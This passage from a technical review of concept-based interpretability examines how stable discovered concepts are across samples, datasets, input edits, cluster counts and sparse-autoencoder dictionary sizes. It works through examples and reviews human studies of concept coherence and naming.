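The pooled dictionary is stable because the researchers selected its latents for stability, so its consistency is not independent evidence that the concepts are right. During the brief training, some of its latents moved towards directions that recur less often. Because this training rewards reconstruction, Gerasimov and colleagues infer that these directions help to rebuild the activations and are not just random artefacts.

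## Consistency across datasets

The concepts that a method returns depend on the inputs it analyses, as well as on the network and the random seed. Suppose a method finds a wheel concept in 1,000 photographs of police vans. Researchers can change the data in three ways:

- They can take another sample of the same data, here 1,000 other photographs of police vans. If the concept disappears, it came from peculiarities of the first sample.
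- They can use another dataset, such as photographs of bicycle shops. This shows whether the concept and its label still hold outside the data in which the method found them.
- They can make small edits to the inputs, such as adding faint noise to a photograph or replacing a word with a synonym. If the wheel stays in the picture but the concept's activity changes greatly, the activity depends on something other than wheels.

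### Another sample of the same data

In their 2023 comparison of k-means, NMF and PCA, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from 1,000-image subsets of a class's images. They matched the concept vectors one-to-one across subsets and computed the cosine similarity of each matched pair. A lower stability score is better, so the score is presumably one minus the average cosine similarity. The table shows this score and the relative reconstruction error for three image classifiers, averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

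| Method | Stability score, EfficientNetV2 | Stability score, ResNet50 | Stability score, MobileNetV2 | Error, EfficientNetV2 | Error, ResNet50 | Error, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

PCA has the lowest reconstruction error but is by far the least stable method. K-means is the most stable, with the highest error. NMF's stability score is less than half of PCA's (lower is more stable), and its reconstruction error is only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's.

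PCA's instability may seem odd, since it returns the same vectors for the same activations whatever the seed. But a new sample can turn its axes a long way if the activations vary about equally in two directions. If a and b are the variances along two axes and c is their covariance, the angle θ between the first axis and the direction of greatest variance satisfies

tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b)

Suppose the true variances are 1 and 0.98 and the true covariance is 0. In a sample of 1,000 images, chance alone typically produces a covariance of about 0.03, which is enough to turn the axis by 36 degrees. If the second variance were 0.5, the same covariance would turn it by only 3 degrees.

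The comparison may also overstate k-means' consistency. All its centres come from images of one class, so they share the class's average activation and tend to have high cosines with one another. Suppose each centre is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and its own vector of length 0.3, with all these vectors at right angles. Two different centres then have a cosine of 1/1.09, or 0.92, which gives a score of 0.08 even though they have only the shared vector in common. PCA's vectors are at right angles to one another, so a wrong match raises its score much more. Comparing different centres from a single run would show how much of k-means' advantage comes from this overlap.

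#### Concept vectors in object detectors

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, tested CAVs in three classifiers and three object detectors, which are networks that locate and name the objects in a picture. For the detectors, they ran the discovery method ICE on photographs of people, inspected 30 of its concepts and kept three, which they labelled "head", "torso" and "legs". They pasted image patches of each concept onto random noise to make 100 examples, and trained a CAV 15 times. Their stability measure is

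S = (average F1 score) × (average cosine between the CAVs of different runs)

The F1 score is 1 if a CAV detects every example of its concept and nothing else. The runs differed in how training started, so comparing them only partly tests resampling. Mikriukov and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from 20 to 80, and stability rose as they added examples. They recommend at least 40 to 60 examples per concept, because going up to 80 usually added little.

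The size of the CAVs strongly affected how consistent they were across runs. In the earliest layer tested of the detector YOLOv5, full-size CAVs, which covered every position in the image, had an average cosine of only 0.35 across runs. Averaging the activations over all positions before computing the CAVs raised it to 0.98. CAVs that classified well could still vary in direction. In the last layer tested of the classifier EfficientNet, the full-size CAVs had an F1 score of 0.98 but an average cosine of 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees.

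### Another probe dataset

Typical bedroom photographs can differ from one dataset to another. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. ADE20k contains about 20,000 images and Pascal about 10,000, and people have labelled the objects and their parts in both. All the methods they tested explain the network using these predefined concepts rather than discovering their own.

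The first test used a simple regression to predict the network's output from the labelled concepts. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also important for corn fields. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

They then used network dissection to label 123 neurons with each dataset. The main text reports that 60 neurons received very different labels, while the appendix reports 69. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron could respond to both concepts, but only 7 of the 69 passed the method's 4% overlap threshold for both labels.

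Finally, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for 32 concepts on ADE20k and again on Pascal. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.078 according to the paper's text, or 0.087 according to its table. Yet both sets of vectors classified well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random one without it.

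Retraining alone is unlikely to produce such a gap. In the last ResNet50 layer that Mikriukov and colleagues tested, CAVs with one number per channel still had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 across runs on the same data.

#### Why two good classifiers can point in different directions

A low cosine between CAVs doesn't show that the network represents the concept differently in the two datasets. A classifier's vector depends on how the concept shifts the activations, but also on how much the activations vary for other reasons. For two groups with normally distributed activations and the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has the direction

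w = Σ⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference between the groups' average activations. Suppose a chair raises two independent coordinates by 1 each in both datasets, so that Δ = (1, 1). In the first dataset, the variances of the coordinates are 0.1 and 1, and in the second they are 1 and 0.1. The best vectors are then (10, 1) and (1, 10), since each classifier relies on the less noisy coordinate. Their cosine is 0.20, although chairs have exactly the same effect on the network in both datasets.

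In this example, each vector has an AUC of about 0.99 on its own dataset and 0.78 on the other. Testing every CAV on the other dataset would therefore be more informative than the cosine. If the "chair" vector still worked as a chair classifier on the other dataset, researchers could use it on both despite the low cosine.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and then uses it to recognise the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such an explanation makes sense only if beds are easier to learn than bedrooms. To check, they trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They scored each classifier by its average precision, adjusted for how common the concept was. Average precision is high if the classifier ranks images with the concept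 above those without it.

The median score was 7.6% for concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, but 37.5% for scene classes. For a dataset of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. Activations from a network trained on scenes gave similar results for the Broden concepts.

An explanation might still use only the easier concepts, so Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten randomly chosen scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For example, "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and its five concepts scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet").

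A network can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable prediction, so Ramaswamy and colleagues go too far in concluding that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easily learnable. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. The class is then easier to recognise than any of its cues, even though the network uses all five. The finding does rule out the simpler explanation that the network detects each object reliably and then infers the scene from those objects.

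### What carries over to discovered concepts

The result for neuron labels applies most directly to sparse autoencoders. Network dissection labels neurons, which are fixed parts of the network, and changing only the labelled images changed one neuron's label from "pool table" to "horse". The labels of a sparse autoencoder's latents also depend on the dataset that researchers search for examples, so the same latent could easily get different labels from two datasets.

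The CAV result applies less well to discovered concepts. A k-means centre or an autoencoder's concept vector isn't the direction of a classifier, so the example with the chairs doesn't cover them. But a discovery method also learns its dictionary from a dataset, and tends to miss patterns that are rare in it. Even with the same network, a small dictionary trained on Pascal would be more likely to include a concept for dogs than one trained on ADE20k.

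The learnability problem is different for discovered concepts. A method computes a discovered concept's value directly from the activations, so the concept can always be decoded from them, but what its label describes may not be. If a latent is labelled "bed" but beds are hard to recognise from the activations, the latent is probably active for something that only partly overlaps with beds.

### One neuron in four collections of text

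A single neuron can also appear to stand for different concepts in different texts. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran more than 600,000 sentences through BERT, an older language model. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each collection, the researchers looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most.

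Neuron 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to Quora questions about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia collection, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date, and in the novels, they described people pulling things out of bags and pockets. Someone who had seen only one collection would probably have given the neuron a confident label. The neurons that the researchers annotated had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

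Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and 14% of the randomly chosen sets. But they also found one in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions in activation space. A clear pattern in a direction's top sentences therefore doesn't show that the network uses that direction as a unit.

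Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the layout of BERT's activation space. The four datasets occupy largely separate regions of the space, and sentences that are close together in it tend to have similar meanings. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close together, so they resemble each other even if the direction itself has no meaning. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns.

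This suggests three types of concept:

- For a global concept, there is a direction along which the concept becomes more common from any starting point.
- For a dataset-level concept, the direction works only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept is just a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it becomes more common.

To look for directions of the first two types, the researchers sorted each collection's sentences by a neuron's activation and divided them into five equal groups. They then checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group, which would happen by chance in 2/5!, or 1.7%, of cases. It happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four collections, so global directions exist, but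 most trends in one collection did not extend to all the others.

Taking the top ten sentences from every collection can also hide how active the neuron is in each one. In 62% of the comparisons between two collections, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences did not overlap, so one collection's strongest examples were all weaker than the other's. This problem is easier to notice with a sparse autoencoder because a latent can be exactly zero throughout a dataset. But if the latent is active at all, its strongest examples can still hide how active it is.

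### Small edits to the input

A sentence should keep most of its concepts when a single word changes to a synonym. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on five autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. A language model wrote 50 versions of each input, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The researchers compared the k most active latents before and after the edit:

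overlap = (number of latents in both sets) / k

Between 66% and 73% of the latents remained, so substituting a single synonym changed roughly 30% of the set. None of the latents the researchers tested individually switched on or off, but they had chosen those with the highest or lowest activation, which are presumably the hardest to switch. The overlap score counts a barely active latent as much as the strongest one, so much of the change may come from latents near the cut-off.

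Not every change in the active latents is an error. A latent for the token "big" should stop being active when "large" replaces it, and many latents track particular tokens or spellings. But these changes are a problem for people who treat the whole list of active latents as a summary of what a text is about. Edits designed to mislead changed the latents much more, while the language model's own activations still revealed the text's general subject.

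An edit can also test whether a latent changes when it should. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched latents for the image models CLIP and DINOv2 with human-annotated concepts, then changed specific attributes to check the matches. They found that the latents' responses can agree less well with the annotated concepts when the dictionary is larger.

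Importance scores can also change with small edits to an image, even if the concept vector stays fixed. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the slope that TCAV uses with an average of slopes over 50 noisy copies of the same image. In ResNet50 and YOLOv5, the two had the same sign in at least 90% of cases in every layer tested. Their sizes differed by up to 31% in the earliest layer of ResNet50, but by less than 1% in the last. A TCAV score counts only signs, so noise should affect it less than it affects measures that use the size of the slope.

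### Explanations stated for one distribution

Arguably, an explanation can legitimately depend on the dataset, as long as it is stated for one distribution of inputs. For example, neuron 239 can overlap most with pool tables in ADE20k and with horses in Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly hold that an explanation applies only to images like those in the probe dataset, and they recommend probe data similar to the network's training data. The dataset-level directions in BERT also suggest that some concepts have a limited range.

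The reply works well for descriptions of when a part of the network is active, but less well for claims about what that part does, because the later layers apply the same weights to its output whichever dataset the input comes from. If neuron 239 responds to some shape that pool tables and horses share, neither label identifies what the later layers receive, even if each is accurate for its own dataset.

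The reply also requires the probe data to resemble the inputs that people want explained. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the scene classifier's last layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The new layer used the full activations, not just a list of concepts, but still matched only 63.7% of the predictions with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. The figure was 89.3% for a bird classifier whose probe and training images came from the same dataset. An explanation based on Pascal is therefore a poor guide to how the scene classifier treats the photographs it was meant to classify.

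Concepts that change between two samples from the same distribution are a problem even if the explanation is only meant to apply to that distribution. An explanation limited to one distribution is also little help to someone who wants to use concepts to monitor a network for unusual inputs, which are the least likely to resemble the probe dataset.

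## Sensitivity to the number of clusters and other settings

Before a method returns any concept, an analyst has to decide how to cut up the inputs, which layer to use, how to measure similarity, which algorithm to run, how many concepts to ask for and which results to discard. Each decision can change the concepts, even if the network, the data and the random seed stay the same.

For ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 images per class and cut each one into 15, 50 and then 80 segments, about 7,250 segments in all. They compared the segments by the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between their activations in "mixed_8", a late layer of the classifier Inception-V3, and grouped them with k-means at k = 25. They kept only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre, and only clusters that met one of three conditions:

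- The segments come from more than half of the images.
- They come from more than a quarter of the images, and there are more segments than images.
- There are more than twice as many segments as images.

Twenty-five clusters of 40 segments hold 1,000 segments in total, so at least 86% of all segments never appear in a concept. ACE's concepts therefore look more uniform than the k-means clusters they come from.

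Ghorbani and colleagues chose these values partly by trial. They compared several layers and found that earlier ones were better at grouping textures and colours, later ones were better at grouping objects, and mixed_8 was the best compromise. They also tried two clustering algorithms that don't need a preset k. One, affinity propagation, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge. They report that k-means with 25 clusters worked best, but give no scores for the alternatives. They suggest tuning the settings for each class, because a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city scene.

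Later methods changed nearly all of these settings. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) clustered words instead of image segments. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) clustered moments in time series, such as machine vibrations.

| Choice | ACE | Sajjad and colleagues | CENDRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of input | Image segments at three resolutions | Words in their sentences | Single time steps |
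| Layer | One late layer | Every layer separately | Several layers joined together |
| Algorithm | k-means | Hierarchical clustering, which keeps merging the closest clusters | k-means, then merging |
| Number of concepts | 25 per class | 1,000 per layer | Set automatically |
| Outliers | Removed | Kept | Kept |

There is little evidence on the effect of segmentation alone. In Yeh and colleagues' test with planted shapes, ACE did about equally well with segments and with patches. Segmentation may matter more for photographs, where objects have less obvious edges.

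### Choosing k for six points

*MEME* (2020) sets out the usual expectation that more clusters give finer concepts. A small example shows where this fails. Suppose six segments have activations at 0, 1, 4, 5, 9 and 10 on a line. K-means is designed to minimise the error, which is the sum of squared distances between the points and their cluster centres.

| k | Best clusters | Error | Average silhouette |
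|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All six points | 82.8 | Not defined |
| 2 | {0, 1, 4, 5} and {9, 10} | 17.5 | 0.64 |
| 3 | {0, 1}, {4, 5} and {9, 10} | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| 4 | Two pairs and two single points | 1.0 | About 0.5 |

With k = 2, the first two pairs merge. With k = 3, each pair has its own cluster. With k = 4, one pair has to split. Splitting any of the three gives the same error, so which pair splits depends on the random seed.

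Running k-means with many seeds and keeping the result with the lowest error doesn't resolve this tie, but it does help when an unlucky start leads to a poor solution. At k = 2, for example, k-means can get stuck at {0, 1} and {4, 5, 9, 10}, with an error of 26.5, and a few more runs will usually find the better solution.

#### The elbow rule

Under the elbow rule, an analyst plots the error against the number of clusters, k, and chooses the value after which adding clusters hardly reduces the error. Going from two clusters to three reduces the error by 16, and going from three to four reduces it by only 0.5, so the rule gives k = 3. But the sharpest bend in the curve is at k = 2, where the reduction per extra cluster drops from 65.3 to 16. Two analysts could therefore choose different values of k from the same curve, even with data this tidy.

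#### The silhouette rule

The silhouette of a point compares its own cluster with the nearest other one:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A point alone in its cluster gets 0. For the point at 5, a is 1 and b is 4.5 when k = 3, so its silhouette is 0.78. When k = 2, a rises to 3.33 and the silhouette falls to 0.26. The rule is to choose the k with the highest average silhouette, which is again 3. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, defaults to the k with the best silhouette and lets users see the scores for other values of k.

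The silhouette rule favours widely separated groups. If we move the last pair from 9 and 10 to 19 and 20, the average silhouette is 0.86 for k = 2 and 0.81 for k = 3. The rule now gives k = 2, although the first four points haven't moved and still form two pairs.

#### The adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index measures how far two clusterings of the same points agree. Let P₁ and P₂ be the numbers of point pairs that each clustering puts together, B the number that both put together, and N the number of all possible pairs. Then

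ARI = (B − E) / (M − E), with E = P₁P₂ / N and M = (P₁ + P₂) / 2

E is the value of B expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Six points make 15 pairs. Two different solutions for k = 4 each put two pairs together and have one of those pairs in common, so E is 0.27, M is 2 and the index is 0.42. Comparing the solutions for k = 2 and k = 3 gives almost the same value, 0.44, even though the clusters for k = 3 only subdivide those for k = 2, whereas each solution for k = 4 puts together a pair that the other separates.

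To distinguish these cases, we can also calculate the share of pairs grouped together in the finer clustering that stay together in the coarser one. This share is three out of three when comparing k = 3 with k = 2, and one out of two for the two k = 4 solutions, where neither is finer.

### Findings that hold while the clusters change

Sajjad and colleagues found that neither rule worked for language models. They took 25,000 different words, with about ten example sentences for each, and clustered the words' activations at every layer of seven models. The error kept falling as k increased, with no elbow, and a large k produced many clusters of fewer than five words. The silhouette was highest at k = 10, which would put an average of 25,000 activations in each cluster. A few widely separated groups may have hidden the finer ones, as in the example with the moved pair. Sajjad and colleagues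 tried values from 200 to 1,600 and chose 1,000 as a reasonable balance.

They then compared the clusters with categories from linguistics, and counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to one category. Between 44% and 72% of the clusters matched, depending on the model. In most models, clusters based on suffixes and other word fragments were most common in the lower layers, and those based on grammar were most common in the higher layers. The pattern was much the same with 600 clusters.

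The results hardly depend on k, even though no k stands out as correct. These findings are compatible because the two rules measure how clearly the clusters are separated, while the main finding compares layers at the same k. The share of matches surely does depend on k, because a larger k gives smaller clusters, which match more easily. If 30% of words are nouns, two random words are both nouns 9% of the time, but ten random words include at least nine nouns only about 0.01% of the time. As long as this inflation is similar in every layer, it doesn't change which layers have the most grammatical clusters.

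The evidence for this robustness is fairly narrow. The two values of k differ by less than a factor of two, and similar curves don't show that any particular cluster appears at both values. The results support a claim about where models represent grammar, but they don't establish that any one of the 1,000 clusters is a concept the model has.

The best k can also depend on what people do with the concepts. For a text classifier in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), performance barely changed between 10 and 50 concepts, but above 20 the concepts became less meaningful and less distinct, so performance alone was not enough to choose k. *ConSim* (2025) tested between 3 and 500 concepts and found that the best number was often very high, which it attributes to showing only the most important concepts in each explanation. By contrast,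 participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study preferred explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

### Measuring how much a setting matters

CENDRe doesn't require the analyst to choose k. K-means first divides the activations into J micro-clusters, 50 by default. The method then merges these into a smaller number of concepts, namely the number with the highest average silhouette. The analyst still has to choose J, so Holzapfel and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They tried ten values of J between 11 and 3,200, with 11 seeds each, on four artificial datasets with planted patterns. For each score y they estimated the share of the variance that is due to J:

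S = Var(average of y at each J) / Var(y)

They repeated this for a version that uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and sets the number of clusters itself.

| Score | Silhouette: due to J | Silhouette: due to seed | HDBSCAN: due to J | HDBSCAN: due to seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the planted patterns | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Correctness of the importance scores | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
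| Number of concepts | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The silhouette version depends little on J. The HDBSCAN version is much more sensitive, and on one dataset each doubling of J added 3.7 concepts on average. Choosing k automatically can therefore just make the results depend on another setting instead.

The share of the variance that a setting accounts for also depends on how much the seeds vary, so a small share doesn't always mean a small effect. Suppose two seeds score 0.50 and 0.80 with one value of J, and 0.54 and 0.84 with another. J accounts for 2% of the variance. If the seeds instead scored 0.64 and 0.66 with the first value and 0.68 and 0.70 with the second, J would account for 80%. In both cases, changing J changes the score by 0.04.

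In Holzapfel and colleagues' experiment, each seed also corresponded to a separately trained network, so the 0.70 includes differences between networks as well as randomness in the clustering. Analysts usually have a single network, for which J's share could be larger. The silhouette version also considered at most ten concepts, which limited how much J could change the number of concepts.

### The choice of layer

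ACE measures a concept's importance in one layer, and the result may be different in another. Nicolson and colleagues, in *Explaining Explainability*, tested whether a concept vector can keep the same effect from layer to layer. Let f be the computation between two layers. They call a vector v₁ in the first layer and v₂ in the second consistent if, for every activation a,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

If f only multiplies by a matrix W, the vector v₂ = Wv₁ satisfies this. But most networks also contain steps such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose v₁ adds 2 to a single neuron. The output after ReLU rises by 2 if the neuron was at 3, by 1 if it was at −1, and not at all if it was at −5, so no single v₂ fits all three cases.

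Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for "striped" in two layers of a ResNet-50. The CAVs came closer to being consistent with each other than random vectors did, but even a vector optimised for consistency left some error. Some error is almost inevitable under such a strict definition of consistency, so it doesn't show that the two CAVs mean different things.

Nicolson and colleagues also found that a concept's TCAV score can change from layer to layer. In a network trained on artificial images, the shape "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In the ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" in the penultimate layer and no apparent influence in earlier ones. The CAVs classified their concepts with more than 93% accuracy in every layer tested, so a failure to encode the concept in some layers does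 not explain the differences. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that vectors in different layers capture different aspects of a concept, and they recommend testing several layers. This advice also applies when TCAV is used to rank discovered concepts.

### Dictionary size in sparse autoencoders

The dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder corresponds to k, the number of clusters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Each doubling of the dictionary reduced the reconstruction error, from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest. The reductions shrank gradually, without a clear elbow.

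The comparison was meant to test whether a large enough dictionary would contain a canonical set of units. Leask and colleagues call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of atomic units, meaning units that cannot be divided further.

#### Missing concepts

One test of completeness was to add latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already captured that information, which is now counted twice. Latents tended to improve the reconstruction when their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7.

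By this threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, or 43%, were new compared with the smallest. One of them activated on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest counterparts was only about 0.3. Small dictionaries therefore leave out some patterns entirely.

Some of these latents might also be missing from a second autoencoder of the same size trained with another seed. Adding latents from one autoencoder to another of equal size would show how much of the 43% comes from size alone. The seed probably doesn't explain all of the 43%, because in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, autoencoders with an activity penalty, like these, were fairly stable across seeds.

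#### Concepts that split or combine

A larger dictionary can also split one latent into several. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger dictionary. One was active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded text.

Latents can also combine. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while one with nine can have a latent for every combination, such as "blue square". If the directions for blue and square are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the total activity is 2 with two latents but only 1.41 with a combined one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combination, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

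To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the concept vectors of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder described each vector as a sum of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. A language model given only the entries' labels picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the entries also resembled latents from an autoencoder of similar size trained directly on GPT-2.

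This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that the parts are the real units. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the concept vectors, so it left much of each latent undescribed. A network could also represent Einstein as a single unit, in a direction that happens to lie near the directions for "scientist" and "German". Telling these possibilities apart would require changing the "German" part in the network and checking whether its other outputs about Einstein stay the same.

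### The number of active latents

TopK autoencoders have a second setting of this kind, also called k, which is the number of latents that may be active for each input. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent that is active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k, and looked at rare latents, which they defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

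| Setting | Values | Chance that a rare latent stays active |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents, k | 32, 64, 128 | 0.65, 0.59, 0.50 |
| Dictionary size | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.58, 0.59, 0.57 |

Researchers often increase dictionary size and k together, and could easily mistake a decline caused by k for an effect of the larger dictionary. Reconstruction improved as k increased, so choosing k by reconstruction error would have made rare latents less dependable.

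Huang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the cut-off. For example, if k = 2 and the three highest scores are 5.00, 3.00 and 2.99, a paraphrase that lowers the second score by only 0.02 causes the third latent to replace the second. Such narrow gaps became more common as k increased. Among active latents, 94% of those closest to the cut-off dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

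But the comparison doesn't follow the same latents across settings. On average, a latent can be active on at most a fraction of inputs equal to k divided by the dictionary size. With 3,072 latents, that is about 1% for k = 32 and 4% for k = 128, so the "rare" group may contain a different part of the dictionary each time. A larger k also lets in weaker activations, which are the easiest to lose, so the average could fall even if the stronger activations remained just as dependable.

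### Whether several granularities can all be correct

Several granularities can be correct at once if the finer concepts only subdivide the coarser ones. "Vehicle part", "wheel" and "rim" can all describe the same segment, and the clusterings with k = 2 and k = 3 both describe the six points accurately. But each clustering with k = 4 splits one pair, and nothing in the data favours splitting that pair over another. An analyst who gave separate names to 0 and 1 but a single name to 4 and 5 would imply a difference that isn't in the data.

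Researchers can test whether a subdivision matters to the network. With ACE's three ocean concepts, for example, they could replace a wavy surface with a calm one. If this never changed the output, the later layers would effectively treat the two as one concept, and it would make sense to merge them. If it changed the score for some class, the distinction would be real for that network, however similar the surfaces look to people.

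Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible for a goal such as detecting a topic in text, because the sizes can be compared by how well they perform. It helps less in establishing which concepts a network has, because different tasks may favour different sizes.

For claims of that kind, a sensitivity analysis should report:

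- **How the analyst chose the settings.** Holzapfel and colleagues ran the methods that need a fixed k with five values and reported the one that scored best on the match with the planted patterns, which flatters those methods on that score. In *ConSim*, the choice of k used separate validation examples, which is fairer.
- **The effect of each setting by itself, with several seeds per value.** The seeds should change only the discovery method and not the network. Otherwise differences between networks can make a setting look unimportant.
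- **What happens to each concept.** A wheel concept found with k = 25 might stay the same with k = 50, split into rims and tyres, or break up so that some wheels join the headlamps and others the asphalt. An average over all concepts can hide the difference.
- **Whether the conclusion changes.** A finding about layers may hold for every k tried, even if few of the individual clusters do.

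## Whether people recognise the same concept

All the stability tests compare vectors or clusters, so a concept can pass every one of them even if people can't tell what its examples have in common. To find out whether they can, researchers have to show the examples to people. Their studies measure four different properties:

- Coherence: the examples belong together. In an intruder test, participants see several examples of a concept and one image from elsewhere, and pick the odd one out. With m images, guessing is right 1/m of the time.
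- Nameability: different people give the concept the same name. Participants look at the examples and write down a word. Guessing has no fixed success rate, because it depends on how many words come to mind for pictures of that kind.
- Assent: people accept a name that somebody else has given. Participants see the examples with a label and say whether it fits. The baseline is the share of wrong labels they would also accept, which researchers have to measure.
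- Usefulness: the concept helps people predict what the network will do. With c equally common outputs, blind guessing is right 1/c of the time. People who can see the input usually do much better, so the fair baseline is their accuracy without the explanation.

A concept can have some of these properties and lack others. Everyone could spot a patch of sky placed among ACE's police van wheels. If asked to name the wheels, some people might write "wheel", some "tyre" and some "car", although all would accept "wheel". If wheels don't affect the network's output, knowing about the concept won't help anyone predict that output.

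### Spotting the intruder and finding a word

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether ACE's concepts were coherent and whether people could name them. In their intruder test, 30 participants tried to find the intruder among six images. After four practice questions, they answered 15 questions about ACE's concepts and 15 about hand-labelled concepts from the Broden collection. They found the intruder in 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the hand-labelled ones, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

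The result does not show that ACE's concepts are more coherent than hand-labelled ones. The scores differ by about a third of a question per person, and both are too close to the maximum to rank the two sets reliably. ACE's examples also have the advantage of looking alike, because they all come from one class and lie near the centre of their cluster.

In a second experiment, 30 participants chose the more meaningful of two sets of image segments. One set held four segments of the same ACE concept, shown with the photographs they came from, and the other held four random segments from the same class. Participants chose the concept set 95.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Four similar segments probably look more meaningful than four unrelated ones whatever they show, so the experiment is largely another test of coherence.

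Participants then described their chosen set in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym (the paper's figure caption gives 55%), and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. If a question had exactly these shares, two randomly chosen participants would use the same word a little more than a third of the time.

People agree much less about what the concept is than about which image is the intruder, because they can spot the intruder without having the same idea of what the other images share. Three participants may all correctly pick out a patch of grass, one because the other five images show something round, another because they show something black, and a third because they show wheels.

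Different words can also stand for different concepts. For one set of segments, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Someone seen from behind should trigger a network that detects people but not one that detects faces. Other disagreements may have come from how the researchers presented the segments. The researchers mention "bike", "wheel" and "motorbike" as possible answers to a single question. Participants also saw the full photographs, so some may have named the vehicle rather than the segment.

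Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the concepts have consistent verbal meanings across people. This is true of some concepts, but an average of 56% still allows for a lot of disagreement. Comparing these results with the words people give to hand-labelled concepts would show how much of the disagreement is due to ACE and how much to ordinary variation in vocabulary.

### Accepting somebody else's word

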